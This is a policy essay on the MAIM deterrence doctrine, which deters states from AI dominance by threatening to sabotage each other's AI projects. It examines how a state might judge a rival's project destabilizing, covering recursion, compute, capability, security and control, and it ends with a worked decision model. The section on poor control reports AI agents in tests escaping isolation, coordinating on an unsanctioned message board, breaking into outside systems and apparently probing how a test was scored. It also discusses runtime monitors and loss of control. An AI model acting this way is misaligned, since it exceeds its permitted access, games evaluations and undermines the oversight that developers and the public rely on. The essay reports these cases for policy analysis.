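# Who decides which rival AI project is dangerous enough to sabotage

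## Deterrence by sabotage and the judgment it depends on

Superintelligence means AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, but leading AI companies are trying to, and strategists have begun to ask what other powers would do if one state came close. One answer is that they would sabotage the project before it was finished.

The best-known version of that answer is *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers. They describe a situation in which states deter each other from bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any such bid, and they call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction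 (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower dared to launch its nuclear weapons because the other would launch in return.

A threat to sabotage "destabilizing" AI projects is only as clear as the word "destabilizing". Someone has to assess what is happening inside a rival's data centres and decide whether it is dangerous enough to attack. By default, each state makes this judgment itself about its own rivals.

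### The argument

The argument depends mostly on three more terms. A strategic monopoly is a position in which one state's AI advantage lets it impose its will on all its rivals, including nuclear powers. Loss of control means that the people or state that built an AI system can no longer effectively direct it. An intelligence recursion is fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors. Unlike in AI-assisted research, which is now routine, people no longer direct the work.

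The recursion matters because of its speed. American and Chinese AI are probably only months apart, and critics of MAIM have asked how a lead that small could become decisive. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a state whose AI systems did the research themselves might scale up the effort enough to reach superintelligence while its rivals were still working at human pace.

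If a state builds superintelligence and keeps control of it, its rivals may lose their nuclear deterrents. Aschenbrenner (2024), in *The Free World Must Prevail*, argues that the military advantage would probably be large enough to take out an adversary's deterrent, and concludes that the United States and its allies must build superintelligence first. Hendrycks and his co-authors consider the same prospect from the adversary's side. A government that expects to lose its deterrent also expects to lose everything the deterrent protects, and promises of good behaviour would not reassure it much. Hendrycks and Khoja remark that Russia would take no comfort from an American assurance that superintelligence was for peaceful use only.

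If the state instead loses control of its AI, the danger extends to everyone, including the state and its allies. A recursion also makes this outcome more likely, because the AI systems have broad freedom to design their successors with very little human oversight.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* presents the argument as a dilemma in which the rivals lose either way. A rival can therefore judge the project dangerous without working out which of the two disasters is coming. Evidence that the project is safe will not reassure a government that fears the project will succeed.

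In the last step of the argument, Hendrycks and Khoja say that a capable state could disrupt a rival's frontier AI project because such projects are expensive, hard to hide and poorly secured. If every state knows this, none should expect to complete a bid for dominance, and the hoped-for result is a standoff in which no state tries.

The weakest part of the argument is probably the claim that superintelligence could undermine nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks himself calls undermining MAD "a high bar" in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (2025), a post announcing the paper. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect a nuclear arsenal even against superintelligence. But MAIM does not strictly require the claim to be true, only that governments believe it or fear it enough. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and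 Dung, 2026) similarly argues that in a crisis, worries about a disarming first strike could make states quick to attack even if those worries were unjustified.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder that starts with espionage and rises through covert sabotage, open cyberattack and physical attack on data centres to wider hostilities. A mild intervention warns a rival that it has crossed a line and leaves time to negotiate. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn in *Against racing to AGI* that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left, which they regard as dangerously unstable.

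### Prediction and recommendation

MAIM is partly a forecast and partly advice, so people who argue about it are often addressing different claims. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* separates "descriptive MAIM", the claim that states will behave this way, from "normative MAIM", the claim that a world in which they do is the safest available.

Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also estimates the probability of each step in the forecast. For simplicity, he assumes that the United States is the leader and China the saboteur. He gives about a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If it did, he gives about a 60% chance that it would carry out sabotage that set American AI back by at least six months. If that happened, he gives about a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather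 than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these give roughly a 25% chance that sabotage, or the threat of it, holds up AI development in the way the theory predicts. The estimates are one analyst's guesses, but they show how someone can find each step more likely than not and still doubt that all three will happen.

The forecast has some historical support. Rendall and colleagues note that states have resorted to preventive war when they feared a rival could gain a decisive advantage. But they also doubt that this would happen over AI, because policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not work, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. As a counterexample, they cite the Cuban missile crisis, in which the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war. They think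 a government would be especially likely to take such a risk if a rival's leading AI systems were clearly undergoing runaway self-improvement. They add that early stages of this process are arguably already visible in AI coding agents' role in AI engineering.

The advice is less clear. In an appendix of questions and answers, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang answer "No" when asked whether they advocate attacks on rival projects. Much of what they recommend is meant to keep an existing danger from getting worse. They say states should communicate their escalation ladders clearly, build data centres far from cities, and open them to some form of inspection. Hendrycks and Khoja make the same defence, arguing that most complaints about MAIM are really complaints about the race to superintelligence, which would tempt states into sabotage even if no one had written about it.

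The same people are blunter elsewhere. Their Time article for American readers, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, says the United States "must make clear" that any rival's destabilizing AI project will provoke retaliation. The Center for AI Safety promotes the strategy paper by saying that "policymakers must put this strategy into action". Hendrycks and Khoja argue that "disruption would clearly be warranted" if a huge fleet of AI systems in a rival state were engineering the next generation on their own. One reader of the announcement post complained that it kept presenting what its writers wanted to happen as inevitable.

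The "No" is partly fair, since none of these texts calls for an attack on an existing project. But a deterrent threat is a commitment to act under certain conditions, so anyone who recommends the threat also recommends that some officials be ready to carry it out and decide when those conditions are met.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw a different lesson from the Cold War than preparing to sabotage a rival. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, written for the research organization RAND, they look to the developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry and propose making the AI ecosystem more resilient. A state confident that it could ride out a rival's breakthrough would have less need to decide whether to stop one.

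### Where the judgment enters

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write that a state can expect its AI project to be disabled if "any rival believes" that the project poses an unacceptable risk. This condition depends almost entirely on the beliefs of the rival that wants to act.

The condition for sabotage is a rival's belief that a project poses an unacceptable risk, so it can be met even when the belief is mistaken. The rival also decides how much risk is unacceptable, and it has its own reasons for wanting the project to fail. Lawyers would call this a self-judging standard, because the party that wants to act on the rule also decides whether it applies.

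The word "any" also matters because, with several capable rivals, the most suspicious one sets the threshold for all. If three states each had an independent one-in-ten chance of wrongly condemning a harmless project, the chance that at least one would condemn it would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. These numbers are invented, but adding a rival can only increase the total chance. Rivals also have different incentives. Delaney observes that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because it has no other way to compete.

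Nuclear deterrence works differently, despite the similar acronyms. Under MAD, a government retaliates after an attack, so a cautious government can wait, and if nobody attacks, nothing happens. A nuclear strike is, as Delaney puts it, a discrete event, whereas there is no definitive point at which an AI project becomes dangerous enough to justify sabotage. (Whether states could agree on such a point, or red line, is disputed.) A government that waits for an attack under MAIM may have waited too long, so it has to act on a forecast.

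Hendrycks and Khoja openly describe MAIM as "AI preemption": states disrupt a project when they perceive it as an imminent threat, without waiting for an attack, whereas MAD rests on retaliation. They use this difference to answer critics who find MAIM wanting by the standards of MAD, and it is a good answer. But it also means we can learn little from MAD's long record about how well states would judge whether a project is an imminent threat. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the threat of sabotage can deter even if nobody can trace the sabotage to the state responsible. That may be so, but a state that expects to stay anonymous has no reason to think it will have to defend its judgment in public.

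Whether sabotaging a rival's AI project counts as "preemption" is contestable. Preemptive action answers an imminent attack, such as one by an army massing on the border, while preventive action answers a danger that may arise later, such as a weapon that a laboratory might produce in five years. The difference matters because a claim of self-defence is much stronger when an attack is imminent. The proponents of MAIM use both words, writing "preventive sabotage" in the abstract of *Superintelligence Strategy* and "preemptive sabotage" in the Time article. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's efforts to develop nuclear weapons, which looks more like prevention on these definitions.

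Most of the sabotage they describe would be preventive too. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that most projections put months to years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. After that, the leading state would still have to turn its AI into weapons or some other form of power, and then choose to use it against someone. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, stresses that this conversion would not be automatic and could prove unworkable. The best reply on behalf of MAIM is that nobody may be able to stop a rival once it has superintelligence, so sabotage would have to come well before anything that looks like an attack. If that is right, states will always have to decide whether to sabotage a project when they have little evidence of hostile intent.

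The CNAS report, published in August 2026 by Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, recommends that American policymakers rehearse in a simulation when and how they might intervene to keep China from building artificial general intelligence (AGI). The report defines AGI as AI that performs at human level on a wide variety of tasks, a lower bar than superintelligence. The French site Developpez.com, in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*, quotes Stokes calling force the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. According to the Chinese outlet 看看新闻全球眼, in *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026), he wants the Defense Department and the National Security Agency to start assessing what intelligence they would need before a strike on Chinese data centres, and he calls such a strike "preventive".

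Chinese coverage shows how the same reasoning looks to the state under threat. The news site 观察者网, in *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), reported the objection that Stokes was using a technology that does not yet exist as a reason to attack civilian infrastructure. Hendrycks and Khoja would answer that the aggressor is whoever pursues total dominance, and that threatening sabotage is self-defence. Both sides can be sincere, and they disagree about what the project will become, which neither can observe directly.

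A government that sabotaged a rival's AI project would have to explain what test it had used to judge the project destabilizing, and what evidence had led it to think the project met that test. Other states would also want to know who had made the decision, under whose authority, and from what motive, since a country that halts a rival's project in the name of safety also protects its own position in the AI race.

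## What would make an AI project count as destabilizing

Hendrycks and colleagues do not define a destabilizing project precisely. They variously describe it as a bid for strategic monopoly, as something that leaves rivals with "a large disadvantage in AI capabilities", and as whatever a rival believes to be an unacceptable risk. These descriptions and the debate that followed suggest at least six signs a government could look for: an intelligence recursion, a large capability gap, a threshold of compute or dangerous capability, a declared aim of dominance, closed or fortified sites, and poor control of the AI. A project can easily show only one of these signs.

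### An intelligence recursion

Proponents of MAIM rely most on recursion, the use of AI to speed up AI research, to explain why a project would be destabilizing. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class AI research at about 100 times human pace. Even if these copies sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

To use this test, a government would have to measure how much of a rival's AI research goes on without human direction. The test would flag some harmless projects, such as one whose automated researchers were working on safety or whose improvements would level off before they amounted to much. It would also miss a project that kept people in charge but still sped up enormously. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, similarly objected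 that the AI company Anthropic's argument about its own risks had missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

### Whether recursion can be a red line

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney ask where China would draw a line if the United States progressed gradually toward superintelligence. Delaney, writing alone, calls even recursion "quite fuzzy and continuous". He expects "salami-slicing", in which the United States adds computing power and enlarges training runs a little at a time, so that China never sees a jump that would prompt it to act.

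David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier AI, makes a different complaint in *Refining MAIM* (2025). He takes three conditions for a working red line from the deterrence literature. A rival must be unable to do the unwanted thing without crossing the line, and the deterring state must be able to monitor the line and communicate it clearly. Abecassis thinks a line at recursion comes about as late as a line could. AI systems that can run a recursion can also do ordinary software development, so a state could go from acceptable use to a decisive advantage with almost no warning.

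Moving the line back to the development of such systems is also difficult. A model built to be the best at programming will probably also be better at AI research, even if no one intended it. Developers cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be at a given skill, and they can extend its abilities after training. A foreign government would have to track these abilities from outside the project.

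Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the months or years they expect a recursion to last would be enough time to respond. If it proved too fast, they say, MAIM's recommended inspections could help states commit to earlier lines with wider safety margins. But the time available to respond to a recursion depends on what counts as its start. If it starts when the last human researcher stops directing the work, the line is fairly clear but very late. If it starts when AI does most of the work, there is more time, but someone has to decide what "most" means.

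Hendrycks and Khoja put more weight on another reply, that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force. They have not said exactly how destructive it would have to be, but no rival has taken down the power grid. Laws also restrain people despite using vague words such as "reasonable". Delaney, who collects arguments on both sides, adds that nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet or drone would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, yet Russia is probably more careful than it would be if NATO countries never shot any down.

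Hendrycks and Khoja agree that threatening sabotage over a threshold as vague as "AGI" would not shape a rival's expectations, and they want states to narrow the ambiguity through continuing talks.

I agree that a vague threat can deter. A precise line also tells a rival how far it can safely go, which helps one that advances in small steps. But in each of the examples given, the event that triggers a response is visible. Everyone can see a blackout, and radar can pick up a drone. The ambiguity is mostly about how bad the event has to be and how the defender will respond. With a recursion, a government could be vague about its response and also unsure whether the event had happened.

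A bigger problem with the comparison to "reasonable" is who applies the standard. A judge or jury decides whether a driver acted reasonably, after hearing both sides and within limits set by earlier cases. Under MAIM, the state threatening sabotage decides for itself whether a project is destabilizing. The ambiguity that deters a rival therefore also leaves that state free to condemn a harmless project or overlook a dangerous one run by an ally. This freedom may also weaken the deterrent, because a state that cannot tell which projects are safe from sabotage gains little by holding back. Talks could fix some of this, but any limits they set on when a state may sabotage a project would also show rivals how far they could advance in small steps without provoking an attack.

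### When "AI-assisted" becomes "fully autonomous"

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the most detailed figures on how close a company is to this line. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes how Anthropic measured AI's role in its internal research and development in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic used a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, the AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories of varying breadth. Claude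 then investigated how people and AI had carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model graded the work on the scale. The AI at least collaborated in more than 90% of the work but was not fully autonomous in any of it.

On a literal reading, the recursion was therefore 0%. It would still be 0% if Claude led all of the work, because "led" is a lower grade than "fully autonomous". A government could count only fully autonomous work, but it would still have to choose what percentage of the work must qualify. If it required 100%, a company could avoid the label forever by having one employee approve each training run.

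A threshold below full automation might matter more. Suppose that AI does a share *p* of the work instantly, and that people do the rest at their old pace, one task after another. The work as a whole then goes 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast. The speed-up is about 1.35 at 26%, 2 at 50%, and 10 at 90%, and Hendrycks and colleagues already find a tenfold speed-up alarming. In real research, AI takes time too and supervision slows it down, but a project could still plausibly reach that speed while people did a tenth of the work. This supports a threshold of 90%, though a more nervous government could argue equally well for 50%.

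Measuring the speed-up directly would avoid the problem of grading tasks, but the answers so far differ. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. A METR team then spent 11 weeks examining the company. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the team estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when it included other companies' models. Both claims can be true because research speed and the rate of model improvement are different quantities, so a rival that wanted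 to condemn the project and the company itself could each cite the one that suited them.

METR had far better access to Anthropic than any foreign government could expect, and it was still unsure. METR writes in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers, so readers have to take much of the assessment on trust.

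People also disagree about what these numbers imply. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, which is much the same as an intelligence recursion, less than a year away. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz thinks that four conditions for it remain unmet, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous*. Anthropic writes "We are not there yet" in *When AI builds itself*. But the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a September essay that recursive self-improvement had begun across the industry, according to *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum. He may have meant only the partial process already under way, but a foreign official looking for an admission that the full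 process had begun could still quote him.

The company currently decides which threshold applies to it. Anthropic updated its threshold for automated AI research in its August 2026 *Risk Report*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators from several organizations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. This would make the 26% figure easier to check, but someone would still have to tell the evaluators what percentage counts as a recursion.

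### A large capability gap

A government might care more about how far ahead a rival gets than about how the rival does its research. Delaney argues that no particular level of AI brings supremacy, and that China is unlikely to lose its power if its systems stay nearly as good as America's. A reader who defended MAIM in a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article agreed that the gap matters most, and connected it to recursion. If recursion makes progress ten times faster, a three-month lead is worth 30 months of ordinary progress.

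Comparing the best public models from both countries on the same tests could badly understate the lead, because companies keep some models to themselves. METR, for example, examined results from unreleased models at Anthropic.

Even a perfect measurement of the gap between projects could make the leader look destabilizing because of its rival's mistakes. Delaney notes that many influential people in China doubt that today's language models will scale to superintelligence. If they steered Chinese research toward other approaches and turned out to be wrong, the gap would widen without any change in what American companies were doing. If several reckless projects stayed level with one another, the gap would be small, but the danger of losing control would be as great as ever.

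It is also unclear how large a gap would justify sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish a strategic monopoly from "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state subdue its adversaries without upsetting nuclear deterrence. Their gravest warnings are about the monopoly, but a state facing subnuclear dominance might not want to wait.

### Compute and dangerous capabilities

Abecassis would avoid late and blurry lines by drawing them much earlier, at the fabrication of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Chips and data centres are physical things that governments can count. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss compute mainly in the context of keeping AI from terrorists, but they report a correlation of over 95% between the compute that goes into a model and its performance on standard benchmarks.

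A line based on compute alone would make states more likely to attack data centres that only run consumer services, because the same chips can run those services and train frontier models. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about such attacks. Abecassis accepts that his approach would delay some of AI's benefits. In effect, he would restrict many harmless projects to be sure of stopping the dangerous ones.

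A compute threshold could also miss the projects that matter most. Barnett and Scher (2025) point out in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that states would have little early warning if a little more training on existing models were enough to produce a dangerous capability. They add that a state whose AI systems could already automate research might break out very quickly even with limited compute.

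The alternative is to test for the dangerous capability itself. Barnett and Scher give the example of training a model to some advanced level of skill in cyberattack. An appendix to *Superintelligence Strategy* lists highly sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research as critical capabilities. But the same paper reports that some AI systems had already passed expert level on many virology benchmarks by early 2025, so a threshold set there would have counted existing projects as destabilizing from the start. Skill at finding software flaws is just as ambiguous, because defenders need it to fix them.

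These capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found this for the skills that bear on AI research. One possible substitute for measuring capabilities directly is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of its training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies voluntarily stop at agreed limits, based on loss and other measurements, until they can understand and monitor their systems well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes the proposal but notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. A limit based only on loss could therefore miss many of the capabilities that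 would alarm a rival.

### A declared aim of dominance

Hendrycks and Khoja say that pursuing total dominance can be an act of war, so a government might look for evidence of that aim. It would find plenty of statements that suggest it. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has suggested a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, and Hendrycks and colleagues treat this as a bid for strategic monopoly. Hendrycks and Khoja also quote Amodei as writing that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

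But an advisory commission does not set national policy, and neither does the head of a company, who also has to appeal to investors. A government that relied on their public statements would mostly identify people who speak openly. It would miss a state that kept its plans secret, or one that decided to seek dominance only once it was within reach.

Rivals would discount peaceful statements, and Delaney doubts that such statements could bind a state once it had a decisive advantage. If rivals treat hostile statements as evidence but not friendly ones, a project's statements can only count against it.

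### Closed and fortified sites

Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a state's behaviour could show whether its AI projects are destabilizing. If a state hardened its projects against attack and ignored demands for transparency even as other states escalated, they say, those states would have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions". A large underground data centre is at least a physical object, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that one could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary data centre.

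But innocent projects need security too. Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to protect their models from terrorists. Barnett and Scher point out that security would then have to be strong enough to keep models from non-state actors but weak enough for rival states to watch the project and sabotage it. A company would find it hard to know when its security had become too strong. Delaney lists avoiding the highest level of cybersecurity among the policies that might suit someone who prefers MAIM to an American race.

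A threat of sabotage also gives its target a good reason to protect its project against attack, so the state making the threat may create the evidence it then acts on. Abecassis finds a similar circularity in Hendrycks and colleagues' claim that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish a breach that it would need inspections to detect.

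A company could race toward superintelligence in ordinary buildings with the poor security that MAIM's proponents already count on. Most of the leading projects would look reassuring if judged by their buildings and security.

### Poor control

The last test is whether the people running a project can direct their AI systems. A government could look at accidents, how well the company monitors its AI, and what outside reviewers conclude. All three kinds of evidence existed by 2026.

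In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". METR's president described the incident and wider patterns of risk across the industry to a Senate subcommittee in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026).

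Anthropic has had accidents too. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs when the UK AI Security Institute tested its hacking skills. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, and its usual safeguards were off. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems. A misconfiguration had connected them to the internet during tests that were supposed to be simulations. One case happened in January, but Anthropic found it only in August, after its first search had missed the relevant records.

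None of this amounts to the loss of control that MAIM's proponents fear. The agents at Hugging Face seem to have been trying to better understand a test. But they escaped the limits their developer had set, together and in large numbers, and a worried government could reasonably ask what more capable agents would do. The Decoder reports Anthropic's warning that under full recursive self-improvement, rare cases of misalignment could compound until the company lost control.

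METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report is more useful than a list of accidents because it covers the overall risk. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and training, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was fairly light and relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

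The reviewer thought the risk was low but could not confidently rule out misalignment, and this reassurance would weaken as the models improved. A government could therefore read the review either way, depending on whether it needed proof of danger or proof of safety. Hendrycks and colleagues favour a standard close to the one the physicist Arthur Compton set for the first atomic test, which was at most a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere. Nobody can currently show that a frontier AI project is that safe, so all of them would probably fail to meet it.

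Monitoring figures are also hard to interpret. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's real-time monitor blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion agent decisions in August. The agents may have behaved well, or the monitor may have missed things. The test also penalizes openness, since a company that publishes its accidents looks worse than one that hides them. And a superintelligence that its owners controlled perfectly and used for conquest would pass the test.

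The evidence on both autonomy and control comes mainly from American companies, partly because they published it or let outsiders examine their work. A Chinese project could automate as much research and have as many accidents without anyone abroad knowing. Still, a government that applied either test to what is publicly known would start with Anthropic and OpenAI. An American official who wanted to use that test to call a Chinese project destabilizing would first have to explain why the same test did not apply to American projects.

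## Deciding on incomplete intelligence

A government that applied these tests to a foreign project would have far less information than METR had at Anthropic, because most of the tests concern what happens inside a company, and foreign intelligence agencies mostly see what can be observed from outside.

### What a rival can and cannot see

Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier data centres are hard to hide, because they are so large and give off so much heat that developers cannot easily put them underground. A rival can photograph them from space, estimate how much power they draw and try to trace shipments of advanced chips. Jason Ross Arnold calls compute, chips and data centres the "big three" in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), an essay for AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits. He thinks MAIM relies on them too heavily.

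Arnold objects that progress may depend just as much on new algorithms, new model architectures and more efficient ways of learning from data. Satellite images don't show any of these, and they don't show the abilities of a company's unreleased models or what its government plans to do with them.

He gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released its R1 model in January 2025. R1 cost considerably less than leading American models and needed much less infrastructure, which its developers attributed partly to better algorithms. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations and many leading American developers said it had surprised them. Anyone who had judged DeepSeek's abilities by its chips would probably have underestimated them.

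DeepSeek published R1, so the surprise did not last long. Arnold grants that Chinese companies often release their models openly, which gives foreigners a useful view of their work, though not of the models they keep back.

In other respects, he thinks China has the easier job. Security at American companies is lax, while China's government can watch its citizens closely for signs of spying, and leading Chinese companies must assist it whenever it asks. If he is right, American officials would have to rely more on evidence from chips and buildings, which is the least useful kind for telling a dangerous project from a harmless one.

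Arnold describes how the United States could overestimate or underestimate China's progress. It might see China stockpiling high-end chips and conclude that China was surging ahead, when it was preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. American sabotage would then hit a harmless project, and China might retaliate. Or American spies might miss a powerful new architecture, and China would reach superintelligence first.

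More spying would fill some of the gaps. Hendrycks and Khoja say that intelligence agencies hardly need an excuse to spy on rival AI projects, since that is their job. But a spy who can see how far a rival has got can often also copy its work. A company that found an intruder in its network would struggle to tell whether the intruder was checking for danger, stealing a model or preparing sabotage.

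Public claims help even less. Arnold expects a state that fears sabotage to understate its progress, perhaps through a disinformation campaign designed with the help of AI. Companies looking for investors have an incentive to overstate theirs. An analyst would therefore have to work out who a statement was meant for before judging whether it was more likely to understate or overstate progress.

There may also be little time to work any of this out. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal for an international moratorium backed by airstrikes on rogue data centres assumes, according to MIRI, that AI progress must pass through a level that outsiders can detect and interrupt in time. MAIM relies on a similar assumption. Arnold worries that a laboratory could make a breakthrough and use it before its rivals clearly understood what was happening. Even the months or years that Hendrycks and Khoja expect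 would help only if a rival noticed the start.

### Whether MAIM is to blame

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND warned in March 2025 that states might sabotage a rival's project prematurely, on poor intelligence about its progress, and that the conflict could then escalate. Arnold describes how this could happen between two frightened governments even if neither is anywhere near superintelligence. Each thinks the other will attack if it believes a breakthrough is near, so each wants to attack first.

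Hendrycks and Khoja accept the danger but, as with other complaints, attribute it to the race to superintelligence rather than to MAIM. They suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models. They argue that MAIM's talks and escalation ladders would make such a war less likely.

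A game-theory paper, RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, partly supports them. It starts by modelling the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by sabotaging the other whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. Mutual sabotage is therefore the expected outcome without any doctrine that recommends it. But the model also becomes less stable when it includes the possibility of preemptive strikes, which is awkward for a strategy that asks states to prepare such options. (The payoffs are assumptions, so the model can show where a set of incentives leads but not whether governments have those incentives.)

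Hendrycks and Khoja have a good answer to the charge that MAIM creates the fear, but a policy can still affect how often that fear leads to an attack. A government that has promised to sabotage destabilizing projects, and has the means ready, can act on a false alarm faster than one that has done neither. If its first steps are mild, the mistake also does less damage. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes a different approach based on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience.

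### The decision in numbers

A worked example shows how much of the decision depends on intelligence and how much on other things. All the numbers are invented.

Suppose that an intelligence agency assesses 1,000 suspect projects, of which 2%, or 20, are really dangerous. The agency is good at its job. It flags 90% of the dangerous projects and only 10% of the harmless ones. That gives 18 correct flags and 98 false alarms, so the chance that a flagged project is dangerous is

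18 / (18 + 98) ≈ 15.5%.

More than five in six of the flagged projects are harmless. The agency has not done badly, since a flagged project is almost eight times as likely to be dangerous as one picked at random. But harmless projects are so much more common than dangerous ones that most flags fall on harmless projects, even though the agency wrongly flags only a small share of them.

A second look would help a lot. If the agency examined the flagged projects again with equally good but independent evidence, about 62% of the projects flagged twice would be dangerous. This holds only if the evidence is independent. If two analysts misread the same stockpile of chips, their agreement is not further evidence that the project is dangerous.

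Is 15.5% enough to act on? Let *p* be the chance that the project is dangerous, *L* the loss if the government leaves a dangerous project alone, and *C* the loss from sabotaging it. Assume for now that sabotage always works. A government that wants to minimize its expected losses acts when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*.

If the government thinks the loss from a dangerous project would be 1,000 times the harm from sabotage, it should sabotage any project with more than a 0.1% chance of being dangerous. The flagged project is far above that threshold, but the unflagged projects are above it too. The agency missed two dangerous projects among the 884 it did not flag, so each of those has about a 0.23% chance of being dangerous. By its own reasoning, the government should sabotage them all, so the intelligence makes no difference to its decision.

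| Loss, as a multiple of the cost of acting | Chance of danger needed to act | Flagged project (15.5%) | Unflagged project (0.23%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | Leave alone | Leave alone |
| 50 | 2% | Sabotage | Leave alone |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Sabotage | Sabotage |

With these numbers, the agency's findings change the decision only if the loss is between about 6 and 442 times the cost. Below that range the government never acts, and above it the government always does.

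So the decision depends largely on *L*, which nobody can measure. An official who expects a rival's superintelligence to bring subjugation or extinction could easily put it in the thousands, while one who shares CNAS's doubts about whether AGI would readily turn into power might put it at five. They could agree with every word of the same intelligence report and still reach opposite conclusions. A large enough value will justify sabotaging almost anything, and under MAIM the official who chooses the value works for the state that wants to act.

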